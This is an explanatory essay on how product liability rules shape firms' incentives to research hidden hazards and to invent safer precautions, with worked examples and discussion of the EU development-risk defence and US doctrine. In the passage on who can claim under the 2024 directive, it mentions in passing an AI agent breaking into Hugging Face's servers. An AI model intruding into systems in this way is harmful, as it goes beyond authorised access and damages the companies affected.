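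Courts will sometimes misjudge whether the firm should have done the research. Suppose a court finds with probability e that it should have, and otherwise judges the firm by what it knew. An uninformed firm that takes medium care then expects to pay 10 + 24e, since it faces the expected damages of 24 only if the court faults it for not doing the research. Research is worth 2 + 24e to the firm.

The incentive is right when e is about 73%. If e is lower, the firm will pass up some useful research, and if e is higher, it will do some that isn't worth the cost. The firm will pay for a study costing 10 only if it expects at least a one-in-three chance that a court would fault it for doing nothing. This decision depends on the firm's own estimate of that chance, made years before any trial.

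Shavell points out that starting an investigation can create evidence that an opportunity for research existed. Suppose a firm that never starts has a 10% chance of being found at fault, while one that starts and then stops has a 90% chance, because its files show that it noticed the question and dropped it. The firm that never starts expects to pay 12.4, and the one that stops expects to pay 31.6 plus whatever it has already spent. A firm that finishes a study costing 10 would pay 18 in total. The firm does best by never starting, although the finished study would leave society 9.6 better off.

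Uncertainty can also distort the kind of research that firms do. Shavell describes a physician who listens carefully to a patient's heart but fears that a court will not believe he did so. The physician may order a redundant electrocardiogram because it leaves a record. A company in the same position has reason to favour studies that look convincing in court over those from which it would learn more.

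Strict liability avoids these problems, but how much that matters depends on the product. Shavell contrasts microwave ovens with commercial freezers. If users know little about the health effects of microwave radiation and can do little to protect themselves, and courts would struggle to judge the oven's design, strict liability is the better rule. The case for it is weaker for commercial freezers, because the businesses that buy them know roughly how often the freezers break down, control the maintenance, and decide how much food to store. Undiscovered hazards are usually closer to the oven case.

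### Research that reveals only part of the hazard

Real studies miss some hazards. Suppose the firm can run a weaker test that never raises a false alarm but misses 35% of severe hazards. It gives a warning with probability 0.2 × 0.65 = 13%. If it gives no warning, the chance that the hazard is severe falls from 20% to about 8%, which is low enough to make low care the best choice.

Severe hazards that this test catches add 0.13 × 60 = 7.8 to the expected total cost to society, mild hazards add 0.8 × 5 = 4, and severe hazards that it misses add 0.07 × 200 = 14. The sum is 25.8, so the test is worth 9.8, half as much as the complete study.

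| Rule | Value to the firm of the complete study | Value to the firm of the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Negligence, actual knowledge | 2 | 4.8 |
| Negligence, true hazard | 26 | 14.8 |

Under strict liability and the true-hazard rule, the firm would pay more for the complete study than for the weaker test, but under the actual-knowledge rule it would prefer the weaker test even if both were free. A clean result lowers the care the court requires, so the firm benefits from every severe hazard the test misses. With the weaker test, it expects to spend 5.2 on care, compared with 8 after the complete study, and it owes nothing for accidents caused by the hazards the test missed.

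A court applying the research-duty rule must therefore decide which study the firm should have done. If it asks only whether the firm tested its product, it will reward the weaker test. Under the actual-knowledge rule, firms' spending on testing can also be a misleading sign of how much they are trying to learn.

### Firms that expect to pay for only some of the harm

Strict liability gives the good result only if the firm expects to pay for all the harm it causes. A firm with too few assets to pay 1,000 will disregard the part it couldn't pay, and insurance can weaken the incentive to learn further. Even a wealthy firm may escape payment if victims don't sue or can't win. Faure and colleagues explain that this can happen when harm is spread thinly over many people, when it appears only after many years, or when victims can't trace it to the firm responsible. Someone with a small loss may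 also reasonably decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the expense.

Suppose victims collect damages for only half of the accidents. Under strict liability, a firm that does no research now prefers low care, which costs it 0.5 × 44 = 22 in expected damages, compared with a total of 22.8 for medium care. With research, it would still take high care against a severe hazard, and its expected cost would be 12. The research is therefore worth 22 − 12 = 10 to the firm. It would be worth 44 − 16 = 28 to society, because the firm would switch from low care, at a total cost of 44, to the best care for each hazard, at a total cost of 16.

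If victims collect in only a fifth of cases, research is worth 1.2 to the firm under strict liability. Even after discovering a severe hazard, the firm would take only medium care. With the same rate of successful claims, research would be worth 2 under the actual-knowledge rule. Strict liability then gives a weaker incentive to do research than the actual-knowledge rule, which is the form of negligence that gives the weakest incentive in the main example.

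This is a serious limitation for hazards such as slow-acting toxins, whose victims often cannot show what made them ill. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages, for example doubling them if half of the victims collect, but it would have to know how many victims do not collect. The research may also produce the proof that victims need. This possibility gives the firm a reason to avoid the research, which the basic model leaves out.

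Overconfidence also weakens the incentive to do research. If managers put the chance of a severe hazard at 2% instead of 20%, they will take low care if they do no research and, under strict liability, will value the research at only 0.02 × (200 − 60) = 2.8. An overconfident firm under strict liability may do little more research than a well-informed firm under the actual-knowledge rule.

### Repeating the calculation for another case

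The same steps work for any product and can handle more than two possible hazards:

1. **List the possible findings.** Give each hazard that the research might reveal a probability, using only what people knew before the research.
2. **List the precautions.** Include withdrawing the product, with the lost value to the firm and its customers as the cost. Estimate the chance of an accident for each combination of precaution and hazard.
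3. **Find the best care without research.** For each precaution, add its cost to the expected harm, averaged over the possible hazards, and choose the lowest total.
4. **Find the best care with research.** Choose the lowest total for each finding separately, then average those totals by the probabilities of the findings. If the research can be wrong, first work out how likely each hazard is after each result.
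5. **Subtract to get the value to society.** If no finding would change the precautions, this value is zero and the calculation can stop.
6. **Work out what the firm would pay.** Replace the full harm with the damages that the firm expects to pay under the liability rule. Let the firm choose its cheapest option with and without research, even if that means accepting liability. The difference is what the research is worth to the firm.
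7. **Compare both values with the cost.** The liability rule blocks useful research if the cost lies above the value to the firm and below the value to society. It causes wasteful research if the cost lies above the value to society and below the value to the firm.
8. **Change the doubtful figures.** The most important are usually the firm's own estimate of the danger, the share of victims who would collect, and the chance that a court would fault the firm for not investigating.

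The arithmetic is right only if the firm's gain plus the fall in victims' uncompensated losses equals the fall in total cost to society, because damages only move money from the firm to the victims. If the firm would take something other than the best care, with or without the research, the total cost to society should be based on the care it would actually take. If other companies sell similar products, the findings may also help them, and that benefit counts toward the study's value to society but not its value to the firm that pays for it.

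## Choosing the knowledge by which a court judges the firm

In the worked example, the complete study was worth $2 million to the firm if the court judged the firm by what it knew, and $26 million if the court judged the firm by the true hazard. Whoever writes a liability rule must therefore decide whose knowledge counts and from what date. There are four main choices.

Suppose a company starts selling a wood preservative in 2010, and a carpenter with nerve damage sues it in 2025. Nobody at the company knew of any danger, but in 2008 a university laboratory had published a fish study suggesting that a closely related chemical damages nerves. By the time of the trial, doctors have shown that the preservative itself damages human nerves.

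| Knowledge the court applies | Result for the company | Research that pays off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm actually knew | Not liable | Research likely to justify dropping precautions | A firm can escape liability by not looking |
| What the firm should have known | Liable only if a reasonable maker would have read the fish study or tested for nerve damage | Research that a court would expect | The court must judge research that nobody did |
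| The most advanced knowledge available anywhere | Liable if the fish study was accessible and enough to reveal the danger | Searching for what scientists have already found | Firms have less reason to discover anything new |
| What people know at the trial (the hindsight test) | Liable if selling the preservative looks unreasonable now | Research that prevents accidents | Firms also pay for hazards that no research could have found |

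A court can judge what a firm should have known by the customs of its industry or by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. If the court uses custom, an industry in which nobody tests for nerve damage sets its own low standard. If it uses the most advanced knowledge, a firm can't defend itself by pointing to its industry's ignorance, so a chemical company has to learn what fish biologists know. But much of the knowledge about a product comes from the companies that make it. If every maker of wood preservatives stopped doing research, scientists would know less about the dangers, and the makers would be safer from lawsuits.

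Under the hindsight test, a company that searched hard for a danger and missed it pays as much for each accident as one that never looked, so research helps a company only by preventing accidents. But a company isn't liable for every product that turns out to be harmful. A court may decide that a vaccine was worth selling despite a side effect that doctors discovered later.

### Europe's development-risk defence

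European law judges producers by the most advanced knowledge. In 1985, the European Community adopted Directive 85/374/EEC, which required member states to make producers strictly liable for defective products. A victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. Under the development-risk defence in Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

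Tesauro, an Advocate General who advised the European Court of Justice, defended this compromise as a fair division of risk. In an opinion quoted in Arbour's *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence* (2014), he wrote that producers should bear the risks that can be quantified, and that development risks by their nature cannot be quantified.

The United Kingdom reworded the defence when it wrote it into its own law, protecting a producer if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that Britain had turned strict liability into negligence because a firm could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

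In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the defence does not depend on industry practice or on what the particular producer knew. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field. But the court dismissed the case, partly because the Commission could not cite a British judgment that had misread the defence, and partly because the British Act required courts to follow the directive.

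The European Court of Justice also held that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation, and left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Tesauro had contrasted research published in an international English-language journal with research that an academic in Manchuria publishes in a local journal in Chinese. A producer could be excused for missing the Manchurian paper. On this approach, the fish study would probably count against the preservative maker if it appeared in a journal that chemists could easily search, but a competitor's confidential test results probably would not.

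The defence may not cover a known danger that the producer cannot detect in a particular unit. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the danger was already known. The ruling matters for any product whose maker knows the type of failure but cannot predict individual cases.

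Governments disagreed so strongly about the defence in 1985 that the directive let each member state reject it. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products. Others removed it only for some products. France's Civil Code excludes products taken from the human body, and Spain's consumer law excludes food and medicines. Germany excludes genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts the defence for medicines that patients use as instructed, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws. Several of these exclusions cover medicines or biological products, which are among the products for which companies most often say they need the defence.

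### Software that the maker still controls

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

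Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A company whose servers an AI agent broke into, as happened to Hugging Face, would have to rely on other law.

The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but changes the period to which it applies. The 1985 version referred only to the moment when the producer put the product into circulation, while the new version also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so for many programs this period lasts years.

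Suppose a company launches software for household robots in January 2027. In June 2028 researchers publish a method that reveals a dangerous fault in it, and in September a robot injures its owner. Under the 1985 wording the company could rely on the defence, because nobody could have found the fault at launch. Under the new wording the defence may well fail, because the method became available while the company could still send an update.

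The text joins the launch and the control period with "or", so a company might argue that it only has to prove that nobody could have found the fault at launch. The European Parliament and Council don't settle the point in the preamble. One passage on the defence mentions only the control period, which favours the stricter reading, but another repeats the "or".

The outcome is also unclear if the robot injures someone in March 2028, before the researchers publish in June. The company still controls the program in June, and the defence has no explicit cut-off at the date of the injury. Read literally, the defence could let a court judge the company by knowledge that arrived too late to prevent the harm, though a court may well refuse to do so.

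A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A separate change removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

These changes give software companies a reason to keep following research after launch. But since control depends on the ability to supply updates, a company could shorten its exposure to liability by giving up that ability. It would then be unable to fix problems that researchers found later. The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, although other EU laws may.

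For AI systems, the preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is hard to reconcile with a defence for undiscoverable defects. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted a particular harmful action. A victim could answer that everyone knew the system might behave unexpectedly, much as the blood services knew that some of their blood was infected. The preamble guides interpretation but does not create rules, so courts will have to decide which argument prevails.

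If an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially changes a product, the directive treats the result as a new product that enters the market on the date of the change. A company that substantially retrains its system in 2030 therefore can't rely on the state of knowledge in 2027.

A ten-year limit on claims gives a firm little financial reason to look for hazards that take longer than that to appear, even if the law has no development-risk defence. The link between DES and cancer, for example, was discovered 24 years after the drug was approved. Claims under both directives normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the new one allows 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear.

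### National exceptions and progress

Member states now have less freedom to reject the defence. They can keep an existing exclusion if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and go no further than necessary. The state must also explain it to the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A country could therefore propose to remove the defence for one category of AI system, but not for all products. Finland will keep its general exclusion, according to Reed Smith.

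Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are likely to be late. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Luxembourg and Spain, had made no known public progress.

Germany's Bundestag has since passed a law to modernise product liability, according to a press release from the week of 8 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) had announced the vote for 8 October. The law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky,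 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Delay in implementing the directive matters because a directive binds states, and a victim generally cannot use it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. But until a state implements it, software makers there may be judged under the older version of the defence, or it may be unclear whether software counts as a product.

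### How American courts tried hindsight and withdrew

American courts began with the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they had taken all possible care. Its comment k made a large exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the rabies vaccine, if the seller prepared them properly and gave suitable warnings. Page found that courts applying comment k to asbestos and DES had in effect required victims to prove unreasonable conduct. A maker that hadn't known of the danger was usually liable only if reasonable care would have uncovered it.

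The New Jersey Supreme Court broke with this approach in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Asbestos makers raised a **state-of-the-art defence**, arguing that they could not have warned of dangers that nobody could have known about when they sold their products. The court rejected this defence and held that the makers could be liable for failing to warn even of an undiscoverable danger.

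One of the court's reasons was that making firms pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to look for such hazards. The makers had treated scientific knowledge as independent of them, but the court replied that how much science knows about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on studying it. The court also wanted to spare juries a dispute about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

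The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), where the plaintiff's teeth had become discoloured after childhood treatment with an antibiotic. The court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances and held that a drug maker must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about. The rule still differed from ordinary negligence, because the court held the maker to the knowledge of an expert in the field and required the maker to prove that the relevant information had not been reasonably available.

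California's *Anderson* decision of 1991 likewise limited the duty to warn to known or knowable dangers. The *Restatement (Third)* then made foreseeability part of its definitions of design and warning defects. Under its commentary, a seller must do reasonable testing and is responsible for knowing what that testing would have revealed, which comes close to the research-duty rule. Unlike *Feldman*, the *Restatement* requires the victim to prove that the industry knew or should have known of the risk.

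The phrase "state of the art" can obscure these differences. Arbour reports three meanings listed in the *Restatement (Third)*: what is customary in the industry, the safest technology in commercial use, and the cutting edge of scientific knowledge. A firm can meet the customary standard without doing any research. Arbour also distinguishes the American defence, which concerns what the producer could foresee, from the European one, which concerns the objective state of knowledge.

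### Why a firm may do research without hindsight liability

Ben-Shahar (1998) describes the American doctrine as unsettled and examines how hindsight affects manufacturers' incentives. Under the alternative, a **foresight test**, the court uses only what people could have known when the firm acted. Even under this test, a firm can gain from research, because it can drop precautions if it finds that a product is safer than it feared.

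A second reason is that many hazards come to light eventually. Suppose a firm sees a 30% chance that its new heater has a hidden defect. If the defect exists, injuries will reveal it after two years and the firm will have to change the design. The change would cost $2 million before launch and $15 million afterwards, because it would then require new factory tools and a recall. Research that would find any such defect before launch therefore saves the firm 0.3 × $13 million = $3.9 million on average, even if the firm owes nothing to the people hurt in those two years.

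If those people would suffer $40 million in harm, the same research is worth 0.3 × ($13 million + $40 million) = $15.9 million to society. The firm has a reason to do it, but counts only about a quarter of the benefit. It has even less reason if the hazard is likely to stay hidden until after the product is off the market.

The incentive to research risks can weaken further once a product is in use. Ben-Shahar (2005) finds that the law discourages manufacturers from learning more about the risks of products already on sale. Research that leads to a recall may save lives, but it can also alert earlier victims to their claims. The paper opens with the example of Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx, which the press expected to set off many lawsuits against the company.

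### Innovation and insurance

The usual argument for the development-risk defence is that companies would develop fewer new products without it. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, studied this argument for the European Commission in 2004. In *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues predicted that removing the defence would encourage small product improvements and better production processes but reduce product variety, radical innovation and basic research. In surveys and case studies, they found a shared belief that companies would respond to the added risk by innovating less.

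They also concluded that insurance would become more expensive in some industries, and that insurers would not cover development risks where those risks are greatest. Insurers price policies from past losses, and an unrecognised hazard has no record of losses.

The evidence for these effects is weak, a limitation partly acknowledged in the study. Companies had rarely used the defence in court. Only Finland and Luxembourg had rejected it completely, and their markets were too small for a reliable comparison of prices, insurance and innovation. Large companies also sold the same products in countries with different rules, which made any differences harder to detect. A survey of what companies expect to do is a poor substitute for such a comparison, especially when the companies benefit from the rule. Alaimo and colleagues also found no difference in insurance rates between countries that had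 implemented the directive differently. This is some evidence against the prediction of higher premiums, although insurers may have ignored two small markets.

The innovation and insurance arguments apply best to undiscoverable hazards, where liability cannot produce useful research and may keep good products off the market. But the defence can also protect a firm from liability for a discoverable hazard that no one has studied. The case for removing the defence is strongest for these hazards, because producers often see hints of danger in complaints, returned goods and test results long before outside scientists have enough data to publish.

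Alaimo and colleagues recognised this problem. They supported keeping the defence, partly because it encourages companies to keep up with published science, but warned that it could sometimes fail to make producers advance that science. They suggested two remedies. Compensation funds could pay the victims of undiscovered defects, though this would not by itself reward research. Alternatively, a producer could be liable for development risks if it had been negligent in assessing or reducing them. The defence would then depend on the firm's own research, but courts would have to decide how much research was enough.

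### Research that only the firm could have done

Suppose two companies sell similar insulin pumps, and each holds confidential records from 200,000 devices. In both designs, a rare sequence of button presses doubles the dose. Nobody has published anything about the fault, and only the companies' records would reveal it. One company spends $50,000 analysing its records, finds the fault and repairs it. The other never analyses its records, and a patient using its pump dies from a doubled dose.

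If the court considers only what scientists had established, the second company can use the development-risk defence because nobody knew about the fault, even though the company could have found it cheaply. Conversely, a company that had spent millions on its own tests would still be liable if it missed a fault described in an accessible journal.

A court could read the defence more broadly, because the 1985 and 2024 texts both refer to whether existing knowledge allowed the defect to be discovered, and that knowledge includes testing methods as well as published results. The second company would then lose, since any competent analyst could have found the fault in the pump records. This reading would give firms a much stronger reason to investigate. It could also be harsh, because a method may exist without being worth its cost, as in the extreme case of the billions of miles of driving needed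 to demonstrate a car's reliability. The Court of Justice's ruling that knowledge must be accessible does not clearly settle which reading is right, since only the company had access to the records.

Placing the burden of proof on the producer reduces the problem. European law requires the producer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and a company that never looked will have little evidence of its own. Arbour, citing the English textbook *Street on Torts*, notes that manufacturers who want to use the defence have an interest in disclosing their test reports and expert advice. A company that expects to need the defence therefore has some reason to run tests and keep the results. It has less reason under the *Restatement (Third)*, where the victim has to show what a study would have found, often without access to the data needed to run it.

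## Safety improvements that raise the standard of care

After the insulin pump company finds the fault in its records, it still needs a way to prevent the doubled dose. Looking for one is safety innovation, which faces a different problem under negligence, because once somebody invents a better precaution, a court can require a firm to use it. A firm that invents a safer design also gives a victim's lawyer a reasonable alternative to cite when arguing that the firm's existing design is defective.

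### Who gains from a better precaution

Suppose due care now costs a firm 10 a year and leaves expected harm of 20. (The figures in this section are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.) An invention allows a better precaution that costs 14 and leaves expected harm of 5. The total cost falls from 30 to 19, so society gains 11 before subtracting the cost of the research.

A strictly liable firm pays for both care and harm, so it also gains 11. Under negligence, before the invention, the firm pays 10 for care and the victims bear the harm of 20. After the invention, a court will see that spending another 4 on care prevents 15 of harm, and will raise the standard. A firm that kept the old precaution would then pay 10 for care and expect to pay 20 in damages, so it adopts the new one and pays 14. The victims gain 15, but the firm loses 4 plus whatever it spent on the research, so it would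 not want the invention even if the research were free.

If an invention instead cuts only the cost of the present precaution, from 10 to 6, the harm stays at 20 and the firm gains 4 under both negligence and strict liability.

| Invention | Cost of care | Expected harm | Gain to society | Gain to the firm, strict liability | Gain to the firm, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
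| Safer | 14 | 5 | 11 | 11 | −4 |
| Cheaper | 6 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheaper but more dangerous | 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Society's gain is the fall in the cost of care plus the fall in harm. A strictly liable firm benefits from both, but a firm that always meets the negligence standard benefits only from the first. Negligence therefore favours research that makes precautions cheaper over research that reduces harm. It can also reward the invention in the last row too much. If that research cost 5, the firm would gain 2 and society would lose 3.

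If its engineers had time for only one of the three projects, the firm would choose the safer method under strict liability and the most dangerous one under negligence. Endres and Friehe (2013) show in *Led on the Wrong Track?* that negligence can produce too much or too little technical change, and also the wrong kind, while polluters under strict liability choose the kind that is best for society.

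Even research meant only to save money can raise the standard of care. Suppose the present precaution costs 10 and leaves harm of 20, for a total of 30. A stricter precaution costs 25 and leaves harm of 8, for a total of 33, so courts do not require it. An invention then cuts the cost of every precaution by 40%. The present precaution now costs 6, for a total of 26, and the stricter one costs 15, for a total of 23. If courts now require the stricter one, the firm pays 15 instead of 10. The firm loses 5 from the invention, although society gains 7 because the total falls from 30 to 23.

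The problem is smaller when the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the risk. They would pay up to 15 more for the safer product, which more than covers the extra 4. The problem is most serious when the victims are strangers, such as people living near a factory.

### Setting the standard before the research

The firm loses 4 because the court raises the standard in response to the invention. A regulator could instead announce the standard first and leave firms to find the cheapest way of meeting it. *It's all in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2012) models this sequence for two polluting firms. The regulator sets the standard, the firms choose how much research to do, and then they choose how much pollution to prevent. Research always succeeds in lowering the cost of preventing pollution. The regulator sets the standard at the level of care that would be best with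 the technology the firms ought to develop. The standard stays the same whatever they actually develop, so each firm keeps all the savings from its own research. If the regulator also knows each firm's costs and pays a suitable subsidy for research that other firms can copy, negligence leads to the same research as strict liability.

In the example, the regulator might announce that firms must cut expected harm to 5. If existing methods could do this only at a cost of 35, a firm without the invention would do better to keep its present care and pay damages, for a total of 30. With the invention, it would meet the standard at a cost of 14 and owe no damages, so it would spend up to 16 on the research. Society would gain only 11 from the invention, because the remaining harm of 5 would still occur even though the firm would not pay for it. The regulator should therefore announce the tougher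 standard only if it expects the research to cost less than 11, and to judge that it must predict an invention that nobody has made.

Jacob compares regulators who lead, setting the standard before firms innovate, with regulators who follow, adapting it to the technology firms have. In Jacob's models, an invention can change both the cost of prevention and the probability of an accident. Jacob's doctoral thesis, *Règles de responsabilité optimales face aux risques et choix technologiques des firmes* (2011), finds that strict liability is always better with a follower, but that negligence may be better with a leader if the invention mainly changes the cost of prevention. A working paper, *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law*, reaches much the same result for one firm that innovates and another that may adopt the invention. But Jacob's published article, *Innovation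 in Risky Industries under Liability Law* (2015), concludes that strict liability is better however the regulator sets the standard, especially when research mainly affects the risk. The case for negligence is therefore narrow even in Jacob's earlier work, and it requires a regulator who sets the standard before firms innovate, whereas courts usually set it after an accident.

The incentive to invest also depends on whether a court sets one standard for all firms or tailors it to each firm's costs. Endres and Friehe (2014), in *The reasonable person standard*, find that a uniform standard may give firms a stronger incentive, even though tailoring seems more accurate. With the invention that cuts all costs by 40%, the inventor loses 5 under a tailored standard because it must adopt the stricter precaution. A standard based on the typical firm does not change when one firm's costs fall, so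 the inventor gains 4. Society then gains 4 instead of 7, because the inventor takes less care than it should, but under the tailored standard there might be no invention at all.

### Encouraging firms to adopt a safer method

Once someone invents a safer method, other firms must decide whether to switch to it. In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) study courts that can see which technology a firm uses but cannot verify the firm's cost of switching. Such a court cannot simply require every firm to switch, because for some firms switching would cost more than it was worth. They conclude that the court should bias the standard of care upwards or downwards, depending on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm.

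A court could bias the standard upward by demanding extra care from firms that keep the old method. With the original figures, switching is socially worthwhile if retraining a firm's staff and replacing its machines cost less than 11. If the court requires care costing 10 from firms with the old method and 14 from firms with the new one, no firm switches. If it requires 25 from firms with the old method, switching saves a firm 11 on care, and each firm makes the right choice. But a firm that is right not to switch must spend 15 more on precautions that are not worth their cost. The court would have to weigh that waste against the benefit of wider adoption, so it might do better with a smaller bias.

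In a working paper of the same title, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) also recommend judging firms mainly by the safety they achieve, not by what they spend. A firm that learns to get the same safety for 6 instead of 10 saves nothing if the court requires spending of 10, but saves 4 if the court instead requires harm of no more than 20. That limit does not reward a firm for reducing harm below 20, and a court may struggle to measure expected harm when accidents are rare. In the same paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni prefer strict liability if the injurer can adopt a technology that reduces harm, and negligence if the victim can, because the remaining harm then falls on whoever can reduce it.

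### Self-driving cars

*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to a company that sells fully autonomous cars. In the model, the company is the only seller of these cars, while many firms sell ordinary cars at cost. Buyers of autonomous cars no longer have to drive carefully, and liability for accidents passes to the company. The company may have an opportunity to invest in technology that makes its own precautions cheaper, but nobody else can tell whether it had one.

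If drivers and the company are both strictly liable, the company generally invests the right amount. The exception is an improvement that would bring in a new group of customers who find careful driving easy. The company would have to lower its price for everyone to attract them, so it would earn less from the improvement than society would gain. This problem disappears if the company can charge each group a different price.

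Under negligence the company always invests too little in safety improvements. As its precautions become cheaper, the law requires more of them, and the company does not count the accidents they prevent as a benefit. Its total spending on precautions may even rise, in which case it would turn down an improvement that cost almost nothing. Negligence also lowers the price that the company can charge. A human driver who takes due care owes nothing after an accident, so drivers will pay to avoid the effort of careful driving but not to avoid liability.

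De Chiara and colleagues consider several remedies. Lowering the standard of care would make investment more profitable, but the company would then take too little care. A standard that rises on a fixed schedule would push the company to keep up, but might drive it out of the market if the improvement never came. Making drivers strictly liable while judging the company by negligence could increase investment, because drivers would pay more for autonomous cars to avoid liability, but too many drivers might then switch.

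Strict liability also has a weakness, because pedestrians and other potential victims may take less care if they expect full compensation. De Chiara and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability while the technology is being developed and negligence once it is mature. The change would be difficult to time, because a company that expected negligence to begin in two years would have little reason to start a safety project that would take three years.

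The results depend on the company being the only seller, and monopoly can also make negligence the better rule. In *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law*, Endres and Friehe (2011) note that a monopolist already produces too little, and that strict liability makes it produce even less. Negligence is therefore often better if technology is fixed. Strict liability may be better when the firm can invest in cleaner technology, because under negligence a firm that complies with the standard of care cares mainly about how an invention would change that standard.

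### When courts follow custom

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and innovation* that courts often treat the customary precaution as the safe one, whereas in the models courts recognise a better precaution and then require it. Their example is a doctor who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries. For every 1,000 patients, the customary method permanently injures 50 and the new one injures 20, at the same cost. Yet doctors who follow custom may win every lawsuit over their 50 injured patients, while doctors who use the new method may have to compensate all 20 of theirs.

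Rules of evidence can add to this bias. Some state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which makes a new method harder to defend. Another rule lets a court infer negligence from an unusual accident, and an accident looks less unusual if the defendant took conventional precautions.

Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to conventional methods, and sometimes by developing an invention but never selling it. They propose either ending the special status of custom, so that courts compare only costs and benefits, or giving worthwhile innovations the same status. The first option would make verdicts less predictable.

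Negligence law can discourage firms from inventing safer methods, whether or not courts update the standard of care. If courts update it quickly, the inventor must pay for more care. If they stick to custom, the inventor may be liable for using the safer method, while firms that never adopt it avoid liability.

The example of the hypothetical doctor does not show how often courts penalise novelty. *Torts v Technology Accommodating Disruptive Innovation* (2016) takes a more favourable view, that tort law seems willing to leave new technology considerable room. It points out that American courts reject claims that a whole category of product, such as trampolines, is too dangerous to sell. That protects firms that bring new products to market, but it is little evidence of how courts would treat a firm that replaces a customary precaution with an unfamiliar one.

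### When rivals copy the invention

Under strict liability, the inventor gains the full benefit of its own use of the method, but nothing when a rival copies it free of charge. If one rival does so, society gains 22 and the inventor gains 11. The inventor would refuse to do research costing 15, although the research would leave society 7 better off. With nine such rivals, society would gain 110 and the inventor would still gain only 11.

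Economists call this benefit to others a **spillover**. Jacob's thesis distinguishes spillovers during research, for instance when scientists at different firms talk to one another, from imitation afterwards, when a rival takes a product apart or reads a patent. In the model by Endres and colleagues, the quality of a firm's technology is

T = r + σR,

where r is the firm's own research, R is its rival's, and σ is the share of the rival's research that spills over. A strictly liable firm ignores what its research does for the rival. A subsidy equal to that benefit would correct the incentive, as could other kinds of public or joint funding.

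Spillovers can make negligence the better rule. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, find that spillovers distort research less under negligence than under strict liability if the standard of care is close to the best level achievable despite the spillovers. Under strict liability, a firm that does too little research has higher precaution costs, so it takes less care, which makes further research less valuable to it. A fixed negligence standard prevents this by keeping the firm's level of care from falling.

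The 2012 article adds a **double negligence** rule, under which a firm must meet a standard for its technology as well as one for its care. If the regulator cannot observe how productive each firm's research is and must offer all firms the same subsidy, double negligence does better than ordinary negligence under modest conditions, and ordinary negligence does better than strict liability. This conflicts with the result for self-driving cars mainly because the regulator in the 2012 model fixes its standards before the firms do their research, but also because the firms do not compete for customers. Negligence would lose its advantage if a court raised the standard after each invention.

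Research pays off only after a delay, and Endres, Bertram and Rundshagen (2007), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, find that the best of the three rules depends partly on how much firms' discount rate differs from society's.

### Patents, licences and rivals' costs

An inventor can patent the method and charge others for using it. Under strict liability, each rival would save 11 by adopting the method and so would pay up to 11 for a licence. In principle, an inventor who could charge that much would collect the entire benefit. But real patents expire, and rivals can design around them or bargain for a lower fee. Patents can also encourage too much research, as Jacob explains, because firms racing towards the same invention ignore how much they reduce each other's chances of finding it.

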